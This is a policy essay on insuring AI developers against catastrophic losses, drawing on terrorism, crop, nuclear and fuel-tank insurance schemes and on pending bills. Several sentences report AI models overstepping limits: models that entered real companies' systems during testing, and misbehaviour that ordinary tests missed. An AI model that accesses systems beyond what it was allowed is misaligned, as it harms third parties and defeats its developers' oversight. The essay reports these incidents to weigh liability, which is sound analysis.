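After September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, and Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover. If the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as terrorism, each insurer first pays its own claims, up to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for the kinds of insurance involved. Above that, the government pays 80 percent and the insurer 20 percent. Protection stops once insured losses for the year reach $100 billion.

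The government charges nothing in advance for this promise. After an attack, it recovers money through a surcharge on business policies across the country, including those of companies that never bought terrorism cover. The amount it must recover depends on a retention level, which the law bases on the amounts insurers would have to pay first.

Suppose the retention level is $50 billion and an attack causes $30 billion of insured losses. Insurers pay the first $10 billion. Of the other $20 billion, the government pays $16 billion and insurers pay $4 billion. Because the loss is below the retention level, the Treasury has to recover 140 percent of its $16 billion, or $22.4 billion.

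Suppose the losses are $100 billion and insurers pay the first $20 billion. Insurers then pay $36 billion in total, and the government pays $64 billion. The law requires the Treasury to recover only the $14 billion gap between the insurers' $36 billion and the $50 billion retention level. With the extra 40 percent, the surcharge has to raise $19.6 billion. The Treasury may also try to recover the other $50 billion of its payment.

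If the Treasury recovers only the minimum, the backstop is therefore close to a loan after a moderate attack and mostly a subsidy after a very large one. According to CSIS, a July 2026 study by insurers and AI researchers called the scheme a subsidy in practice.

Using this method for AI would require deciding who pays the surcharge. If the five developers had to repay 140 percent of a $9.4 billion government payment, they would owe about $13.2 billion, or $2.6 billion each. That would be hard on them, but the fund would still be financing itself. A surcharge on every business insurance policy in the country would be much easier to collect, but bakeries and trucking companies would then pay for a developer's accident whether or not they used AI. The government could recover its full payment even though the developers had not financed the loss.

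### Fees based on experts' estimates

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), which is separate from the later proposal for a mutual, Trout proposes that the government insure AI developers directly against risks that no private insurer can take. Like Friedman, Trout starts from the problem that bankruptcy limits what a developer can lose. The government would therefore promise to cover losses from those risks, require every developer to join, and charge each one a fee based on how dangerous its work is.

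There are no past catastrophes to base the fee on, so Trout would survey experts, including the developers' own. If they put the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe at one developer at 0.1 percent, the expected loss would be $100 million a year. At 0.5 percent it would be $500 million, and at 2 percent it would be $2 billion. All three estimates might seem reasonable to someone, but the developer's fee would be twenty times as large under the highest as under the lowest.

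Experts who work for a developer have a reason to give a low number. Trout proposes scoring their answers with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than the group predicted. If the experts predict that 10 percent of them will put the risk above 1 percent, and 25 percent do, those 25 percent get the bonus. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as some evidence of what others think, so that someone who privately believes the risk is high expects more people to share that view than the rest of the group does. Under those conditions, an honest answer has the best chance of a bonus.

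Paying survey respondents a bonus for honest estimates is an ingenious way to get information they would rather keep to themselves, but it assumes that they care about the bonus. A developer that could cut its fee by $400 million a year would gain far more from low estimates than its employees could plausibly earn from honest ones, and a handful of companies could easily agree on their answers. The government could reduce this risk by relying mainly on outside experts, but it would then lose some of the inside knowledge the survey was meant to collect.

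The fees would not build up a reserve either, because Trout recommends spending them on safety research, with public money added to the projects that developers support most. The Treasury would have to pay victims of a catastrophe from its ordinary budget. Developers might pay a fair price for the risk over time without saving anything toward the loss, much as American crop premiums leave no fund for the next drought. Prevention is probably a better use of the money if the disaster would be too large for any reserve to cover.

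The federal government already makes insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) wants it to start by running the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This could show how widely estimates differ before Congress promises to pay for anything.

### A backstop in stages

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop but hold it back until there is better information about losses. The government would first build a database of AI incidents and find out which losses insurers won't cover. The backstop would follow the layers of the nuclear scheme, with private cover at the bottom and an industry pool above it. Federal money would come in only when both ran out. CSIS's rough figures, taken from the July 2026 study, are about $500 million for the private layer and the low tens of billions of dollars for the pool.

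Suppose the industry pool is $20 billion and one of the five developers causes a $30 billion loss:

| Layer | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Private cover | $0.5 billion | The responsible developer or its insurers |
| Industry pool | $20 billion | All five developers, at $4 billion each |
| Federal backstop | $9.5 billion | Taxpayers, unless developers repay it later |

The industry would pay more than two-thirds of this loss before the government paid anything. If the loss were $125 billion, the industry's share would fall to 16 percent. CSIS says the federal government also backs the nuclear layers, but under the nuclear law Congress decides whether to add public money. An AI law that committed public money in advance would therefore provide a firmer guarantee than the nuclear law it was modeled on.

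If a government backstop has a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of having to pay $50 billion, the guarantee is worth $500 million a year, even if it never pays out. CSIS overlooks this value when it argues that if optimists about AI insurance are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. The developers could pay the government a fee for the guarantee, as an insurer would for reinsurance.

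Waiting for data is also risky, because a catastrophe could come before the backstop was in place. A database of small incidents would help insurers price ordinary losses, but it might not help much with catastrophic ones. Congress could set the rules for a temporary loan now and leave the permanent guarantee until later. Developers would have to repay the loan, so a mistake about the odds would cost taxpayers less.

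### Whether developers should get the farmers' deal

Governments pay much of farmers' premiums partly because few farmers would otherwise buy enough insurance. That reason hardly applies to the leading AI developers, because there are only a few of them and Congress could require them to carry cover. They could also afford it. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to figures that EconoTimes took from the company's share-sale filing. A fair premium of $40 million a year for each developer would be about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue at that rate. Although Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, a premium of this size would make little difference to it.

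The argument about disaster relief applies better to AI, because Congress would be under at least as much pressure to send money after an AI catastrophe as after a drought. Many of the victims would never have chosen to use AI. A government that expects to help them anyway has good reason to decide beforehand how, since people who have lost their homes or health can't wait for years of litigation. This supports paying victims promptly, but the government could still recover the money from the developers.

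Supporters of public money can also point to AI's wider benefits. If uninsurable liability drove careful developers out of business, patients and other users might lose large benefits that the developers' profits never reflected. CSIS argues that many American businesses effectively can't undertake an activity without insurance. It contrasts the United States with China, where four government agencies issued guidelines in March 2026 to expand insurance for AI and other priority technologies.

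But the harm from AI also falls on people outside the companies. Shareholders would keep the profits from good years while taxpayers covered the worst losses, and a cheap guarantee would make risky products look more profitable than they are. If the government wants more medical research with AI, it can pay for that research without making catastrophe insurance cheaper for every developer, including those whose products do little for the public.

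A premium subsidy makes more sense for a small new developer. At Trout's prices, a compulsory $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Google could easily afford that, but the premium could keep a start-up out of the market. Congress could lower the required cover for companies whose models posed little danger. But a subsidy for a small company with a dangerous model would help the kind of firm least able to pay for the harm it might cause.

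On balance, the farmers' subsidy is a poor model for the largest developers. Public money is much better justified when it goes to victims whom the developers can't pay and the government recovers as much as it can.

### What the bills in Congress would do

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. Those powers might prevent a catastrophe, but they would not set aside money to pay for one or require developers to buy insurance.

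The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to the subject of a fund. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a company's computers during a test, the company might have a clearer claim against the developer. Developers would then have more reason to seek cover, and a fund would have more claims to pay. But a right to compensation is worth little if the developer is bankrupt, and liability alone would not make its competitors contribute. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to come into effect.

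Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. That could eventually give AI what the nuclear system already has, a license that the government can make conditional on carrying insurance. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The Great American AI Act, an earlier discussion draft that Trahan released with Representative Jay Obernolte in June, would make large developers hire licensed outside experts to check their safety measures. CSIS reports that the draft provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

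Some state legislators want to narrow developers' liability instead. Under Ohio's House Bill 628, which was still in committee in early August 2026, an AI system that passed a licensed check would gain a legal presumption against liability for the kinds of harm the check covered. A victim could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of serious wrongdoing, such as intentional misconduct or hiding a known risk. A developer with that protection would make fewer claims on a shared fund, because more of the people its models harmed would bear their own losses.

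## Who pays for whom, and who takes less care

A farmer can't control the rain, but a developer has a lot of influence over whether its model causes a disaster. It decides how long to test the model, how tightly to guard it and when to release it. The developer may take less care with these decisions if a fund bears part of the loss, a tendency economists call moral hazard.

Insurance could well affect whether a developer rushes out a model, whereas a farmer's insurance can't change the weather. This contrast is only partial, because farmers have some control over their losses and developers don't have full control over theirs. Farmers choose what to plant, where to plant it and how to look after the soil, so the same drought can ruin one field and spare the next. Developers can't fully control attackers or a testing company's mistakes.

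### Corn, cotton and rice

Even if nobody changes their behavior, a pool can charge some members too much and others too little for decades. American crop insurance has a target loss ratio of about 0.88 across the whole program. Monaco, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Crop Insurance Loss Performance and Impacts on Farmer Net Support by Crop*, calculated how premiums from 2006 to 2025 would have differed if every crop in every county had met that target.

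| Crop | Actual loss ratio | Change in total premiums, 2006–2025 | Change in farmers' net benefit, per acre per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | Below 0.88 | −$12.4 billion | +$3 |
| Soybeans | Below 0.88 | −$15.2 billion | +$4 |
| Wheat | 0.89 | +$0.3 billion | Less than $1 |
| Peanuts | 1.18 | +$0.5 billion | −$8 |
| Cotton | 1.26 | +$7.5 billion | −$11 |
| Rice | 1.76 | +$2.1 billion | −$15 |

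Rice premiums would have had to double to be correct, and cotton premiums would have had to rise by more than 40 percent. Most of the overcharged counties are in the Midwest, where correct premiums would have left some farmers as much as $16 an acre better off each year. Many of the undercharged counties are in the South, Texas and the West.

Taxpayers for Common Sense finds a similar divide between states. In Illinois, Iowa and Indiana, payouts routinely fall short of the premiums farmers themselves pay, while in Texas, Oklahoma, Arkansas and Florida they almost always exceed them. This doesn't prove that Iowa is subsidizing Texas, because the transfer may be between years. If Iowa has a severe drought only once in twenty years, its farmers should pay in more than they get back in most other years and recover the money in the drought year.

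Corn offers a way to tell the two apart. Schnitkey, Baltz and Zulauf, in *Crop Insurance Performance by Crop Persists Over Time*, report that corn's loss ratio was 2.74 in the 2012 drought and would have been 0.66 for 2012 to 2021 without that year. They think a drought that bad probably comes once in 20 or 25 years. At one in 20, with premiums the same each year, corn's long-run loss ratio would be

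0.05 × 2.74 + 0.95 × 0.66 = 0.76,

which is still well below 0.88. Droughts like 2012 would have to come about every nine or ten years for corn premiums to be right. So part of corn's surplus in ordinary years pays for corn's own droughts, and part of it never comes back. Schnitkey, Sherrick and colleagues (2024), in *Crop Insurance Loss Performance in Illinois and the Midwest*, also conclude that Midwestern farmers pay too much even after counting 2012.

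However, ten years of data can mislead. Rice had the fifth-lowest loss ratio of 15 major crops from 2002 to 2011, but the highest from 2012 to 2021. Someone with only the first decade of data would have concluded that rice growers were subsidizing growers of most other crops.

The overcharged farmers have little reason to leave, because the government pays most of the overcharge. Growers paid less than $5 billion of the extra $12.4 billion in corn premiums. Over the twenty years, they also received $29.6 billion more in payouts than they paid in premiums. A self-financing fund for AI developers would have no such subsidy to keep its overcharged members from leaving.

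### Whether insured farmers take less care

Premium subsidies have a small effect on what farmers plant. In *Effects of Crop Insurance Premium Subsidies on Crop Acreage*, Yu, Smith and Sumner used policy changes that farmers didn't control to estimate this effect across about 180,000 combinations of county, crop and year. A 10 percent increase in the subsidy led farmers to plant about 0.43 percent more of the insured crop. At that rate, a 50 percent increase would add about 2 percent.

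Insurance may have a larger effect on how much care farmers take. Annan and Schlenker (2015), in *Federal Crop Insurance and the Disincentive to Adapt to Extreme Heat*, compared county yields from 1989 to 2013 with the share of planted land that was insured. They found that insured corn and soybeans were significantly more sensitive to extreme heat. Regmi, Tack and Featherstone, in *Does crop insurance influence crop yield impacts of warming temperatures?*, found the same in records from individual Kansas farms. Insured corn grown without irrigation was 38 percent more sensitive than uninsured corn, and in their warming scenario its yields fell by 16.7 percent, compared with 11.8 percent for uninsured corn.

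Insured crops may suffer more from heat because insured farmers have less reason to pay for protection against it. Or farmers whose land suffers most in hot weather may be the likeliest to insure it, in which case insurance wouldn't be causing the damage. In *Climate, Insurance, and Crop Yield*, Bhandari and Miao tried to separate these explanations by using only differences in insurance that should be unrelated to a farm's vulnerability. Using county records from 1950 to 2022, they estimated that insured corn was 36 to 104 percent more sensitive to overheating. The range is wide, but the result makes it harder to attribute the whole difference to who buys insurance.

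### Two firms that pay the same charge

Suppose two AI developers share a fund that covers a $2 billion loss at either company. The careful firm has a 1 percent chance of such a loss each year and the careless firm has a 5 percent chance, so their expected annual losses are $20 million and $100 million. If the fund charges each firm $60 million a year, its income equals its expected payouts and its accounts look sound, but the careful firm overpays by $40 million a year. There is also about a 54 percent chance that neither firm has a claim in ten years, so the difference between them could easily go unnoticed.

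Now suppose the whole difference comes from a safety program that costs $50 million a year. The program prevents $80 million of expected losses, so it is worth having. Under equal charges that always match the fund's expected losses, each firm's yearly cost, including the program, would be:

| Firms with the safety program | Cost to a firm with the program | Cost to a firm without it |
|---|---|---|
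| Both | $70 million | – |
| One | $110 million | $60 million |
| Neither | – | $100 million |

Each firm saves $10 million by dropping the safety program, whatever the other firm does. But if both drop it, each pays $30 million more than if both had kept it, because a firm pays the full cost of its own program and gets only half the benefit. With five members instead of two, it would get only a fifth of the benefit, or $16 million. If the fund charged each firm its own expected loss, a firm without the program could cut its costs from $100 million to $70 million by adopting it.

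In the late 1980s, federal rules began requiring American gas stations to show they could pay for leaks from their underground fuel tanks, and several states set up funds to cover the cost. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009) explain in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* that owners typically paid about $100 per tank a year, whether they had an old steel tank or a new one with double walls. Gasoline taxes provided most of the funds' money. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its gasoline tax to rescue its fund, while Michigan closed its fund and left owners to buy private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks.

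Leaks in Michigan then fell by more than 20 percent relative to neighboring states that kept their funds. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch to private insurance prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. They argue that leaks fell because private insurers gave owners a reason to close or replace tanks before they leaked. The comparison is fairly convincing because nearly every owner used a state fund where one existed, so safer owners hadn't simply chosen private insurance. But only one state made the switch, and a fuel tank is much easier to assess than an AI developer.

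### Charging developers for their own risk

Past claims would give a developers' fund very little evidence of how careful a firm is. If the fund initially thought a firm was equally likely to be the careful or the careless one, it would need about 72 claim-free years to be 95 percent confident that the firm was careful. Crop insurers have decades of harvest data from thousands of farms and still overcharge soybean growers.

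Smaller incidents are more common, so the fund could raise a member's charge after each one. But members might then stop looking for them. Anthropic searched its old test records and discovered that its models had entered real companies' systems. A fund that charged by the incident would have penalized it for that search. A better rule would be to charge more for incidents that outsiders discovered first.

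Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, thinks insurers could set premiums using what they can observe before any loss, including the computing power that went into a model, its results on capability and safety tests, and how widely the developer has deployed it. The insurer would cover the whole company for a year at a time and review the price after a major change, such as a new training run for an advanced model or a decision to let anyone download a model. It would also charge more when unsure of the risk. In the two-firm example, a careful firm that refused to open its records might pay $100 million instead of $20 million, so it would have a strong reason to open them.

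Test results are an imperfect guide, since Anthropic's ordinary tests had missed misbehavior as serious as that in its 2026 incidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that cyber insurers rely heavily on two cruder measures, a company's size and its industry. Such measures can keep an insurer's total premiums in line with its losses, but they mainly encourage a company to do less, and a developers' fund would also want it to take more care in what it does. Insurers can partly make up for this by requiring specific precautions. Cyber insurers, for example, often require customers to use more than a password to log in. A developers' fund could require defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads.

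Weil concedes that premiums would hardly reflect the most extreme risks, because an insurer can't lose more than its capital, however large the disaster. A fund with a $10 billion limit has the same problem. It would pay the same amount for a $10 billion disaster as for a $1 trillion one, so its charges would give members no extra reason to prevent the larger one. Weil suggests that courts could address this by awarding punitive damages after near misses, based on the catastrophe the company nearly caused.

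### Deductibles and expulsion

A deductible, the part of a loss that a member must pay itself, makes care worthwhile even when the fund can't tell the firms apart. Suppose each of the two firms pays the first $500 million of its own loss. By adopting the safety program, the careless firm would reduce its expected deductible payments by $20 million a year and its half of the fund's costs by $30 million. These savings equal the program's $50 million cost, so with any larger deductible the firm would save money by adopting it. With five members, the deductible would have to be at least $1.06 billion, more than half of the $2 billion loss.

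A deductible leaves members with less protection, and it doesn't work if the company can't pay it. Friedman's option of letting the responsible company go bankrupt before the others pay works like the largest possible deductible. But a company already close to bankruptcy has little left to lose, so even this may not make it careful.

The fund could also expel a member that took too many risks. Nuclear operators have something close to this power over one another. To buy insurance from their mutual, they must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and reports on their safety. The mutual uses those inspections to set premiums. According to Trout, the institute once got a plant owner's two top executives fired by passing damaging information to the federal regulator.

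Expelling an AI developer from the fund would protect the other members, but the developer could keep releasing models, and its victims would have no fund to turn to. If the law required developers to have cover, expulsion might shut the company down, which is a dangerous power to give its competitors. A regulator would be a better judge of whether to do that.

### Whether rivals would watch one another

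Friedman's argument that shared liability would lead developers to police one another depends on four claims:

1. A developer would pay enough of a rival's loss to care about that rival's safety.
2. It could tell when a rival was taking too much risk.
3. It could get the rival to change.
4. Better safety would be the cheapest way to reduce its expected payments.

Suppose five developers share losses equally, and one of them cuts its yearly chance of a $10 billion loss from 5 percent to 1 percent. Expected losses would fall by $400 million a year, or $80 million for each member. If the inspections needed to achieve this cost $100 million, they would be worth it for the group, but no developer would pay for them alone, because they would cost more than it saved. Each would hope that another paid. A mutual could solve this free-rider problem by hiring the inspectors itself and charging each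 member $20 million.

The nuclear industry's history shows that companies can share liability for a large potential bill and still go years without policing one another effectively. Congress made reactor owners liable for one another's accidents in 1975, but, as Trout points out, they formed neither a mutual nor an effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Their later action doesn't show that paying in advance makes companies watch one another, because the accident itself may have mattered more than the way they paid for insurance.

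AI developers would also find it harder than nuclear utilities to monitor one another. Nuclear utilities mostly served separate territories, so an inspector from another plant usually didn't work for a competitor. An AI developer would have to reveal unreleased models and security weaknesses to its competitors. Independent staff at the mutual could keep these secrets, but they would need expertise that is concentrated at the developers. Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators do, but the engineers would eventually take what they learned back to their employers.

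Friedman thinks moral hazard could even strengthen the incentive to monitor, because developers who expected their rivals to become careless would watch them more closely. But if they couldn't see the carelessness or do anything about it, they would just expect larger bills.

Part of Friedman's argument holds even if developers can't monitor each other. A tool that detects dangerous behavior in AI models is easy to copy, so a developer can't earn much by inventing one. Under shared liability, though, giving the tool away would reduce the developer's expected payments for other companies' disasters. The developer would only need to know that its rivals might use it.

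Competition law could limit what developers agree to. Friedman expects courts to uphold genuine safety agreements after weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, but suggests that Congress write an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. Sharing incident reports and test methods should be easy to defend. An agreement to delay new models would be much harder to defend because, even if it might prevent a disaster, it might also protect the members' profits.

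Developers might also cooperate to keep standards low. Under negligence law, a company is generally liable only if it took less care than it should have, and courts often judge this by what the rest of the industry does. An insurer that covered every developer could face more claims if one of them invented a better safeguard, because courts might start to expect it of the others. Trout therefore favors strict liability, under which developers would have to pay for the harm they cause even if they had met the industry's standards.

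After Three Mile Island, the nuclear operators raised safety standards across the industry, but they also pressured the plant's owner to settle a lawsuit against the reactor's manufacturer while the case was revealing damaging information. A related risk, and Weil's main concern, is that auditors whom developers choose and pay will grade them leniently. A mutual has somewhat more reason to be strict, because each member would want leniency for itself but would lose money if the mutual were lenient with the others.

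### When insurance prevents more than it encourages

Trout judges insurance by whether insurers prevent more accidents than moral hazard causes. Insurers can help only if companies would otherwise take too little care and the insurers have the means and motive to change that.

| Condition | Why it helps | A fund for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Companies take too little care without insurance | There is something to correct | Probably met, since developers are racing one another and bankruptcy limits their losses |
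| Policyholders are few and large | Inspecting each one is affordable | Met |
| Possible losses are severe | The insurer can't afford to wait for claims before studying the risk | Met |
| Law and technology are fairly stable | The insurer can tell which precautions will pay | Not met |
| The insurer is a specialist, preferably a mutual | It knows the industry, and members can put pressure on one another | Met if developers form a mutual |
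| One insurer covers the market | Competitors can't take the benefit of its safety research | Likely, but it could also keep standards low |

The evidence on pollution insurance broadly supports the emphasis on severe losses. Trout cites studies in which insuring small, frequent pollution sometimes increased it, while insuring disasters such as oil spills seemed to reduce them. Trout thinks the worst arrangement is a compensation fund that collects a fixed tax and does nothing to influence behavior, like the American oil spill fund, which charges oil companies by the barrel. A developers' fund with equal charges and no inspections would work in much the same way.

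The richest developers could avoid much of this scrutiny by insuring themselves through captives. Trout objects to captives partly because they have little reason to restrain a parent company in a race with competitors. A mutual would also lose some of the members best able to inspect the others. Under Friedman's proposal, a rich developer that never joined the mutual would still be liable for its rivals' disasters, so it would keep some interest in their safety.

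### Leaving early and joining late

After ten quiet years, the careful firm in the two-firm example would have paid $600 million for cover worth $200 million. If it left, the fund would have to raise the other firm's charge from $60 million a year to $100 million. In a larger fund, each such departure would give the next most careful firm more reason to leave. A subsidy keeps Midwestern corn growers in their pool. A developers' fund without one would need charges that match each firm's risk, or a law requiring membership.

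A departing member's risks may also outlast its membership. If a developer lets people download a model, it can't take the model back, and someone might use it in an attack years later. Insurers deal with delayed harm by covering either incidents that happen during the policy year or claims made during it. Neither type of policy would cover an attack after the developer had left, and the second could also exclude earlier incidents that came to light too late. To protect victims, the fund could instead cover harm from any model that a developer released while it was a member. It would need to hold some of the developer's savings for several years after it left.

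Farmers tend to join after a bad year. *Managing Heat Risk*, a study of enrollment from 1991 to 2019, finds that a 10 percent fall in yields increases insured acreage by about 4.9 percent for corn and 3.4 percent for soybeans. This does little harm to a drought pool if next year's weather is unrelated to this year's, because the newcomers pay for the risk they bring and may even help the pool rebuild its reserves.

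An AI developer could time its entry much better than a drought pool member, because it knows more than the fund about the model it is about to release. Suppose its chance of a $2 billion loss is normally 1 percent a year but will rise to 5 percent when the new model comes out. If it joined just before the release, it could pay $60 million for cover with an expected payout of $100 million, then leave once the danger had passed. The fund could test the model before admitting the developer, or require several years of membership.

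A start-up that couldn't afford the $1.5 billion share of the reserve in the earlier five-developer example could owe the money to the fund and pay $150 million a year for ten years, on top of its normal charge. If it had a disaster after three years, the fund would subtract the unpaid $1.05 billion from its payout. The start-up could join without paying its full share upfront, and the fund's founders would not be giving away their savings.
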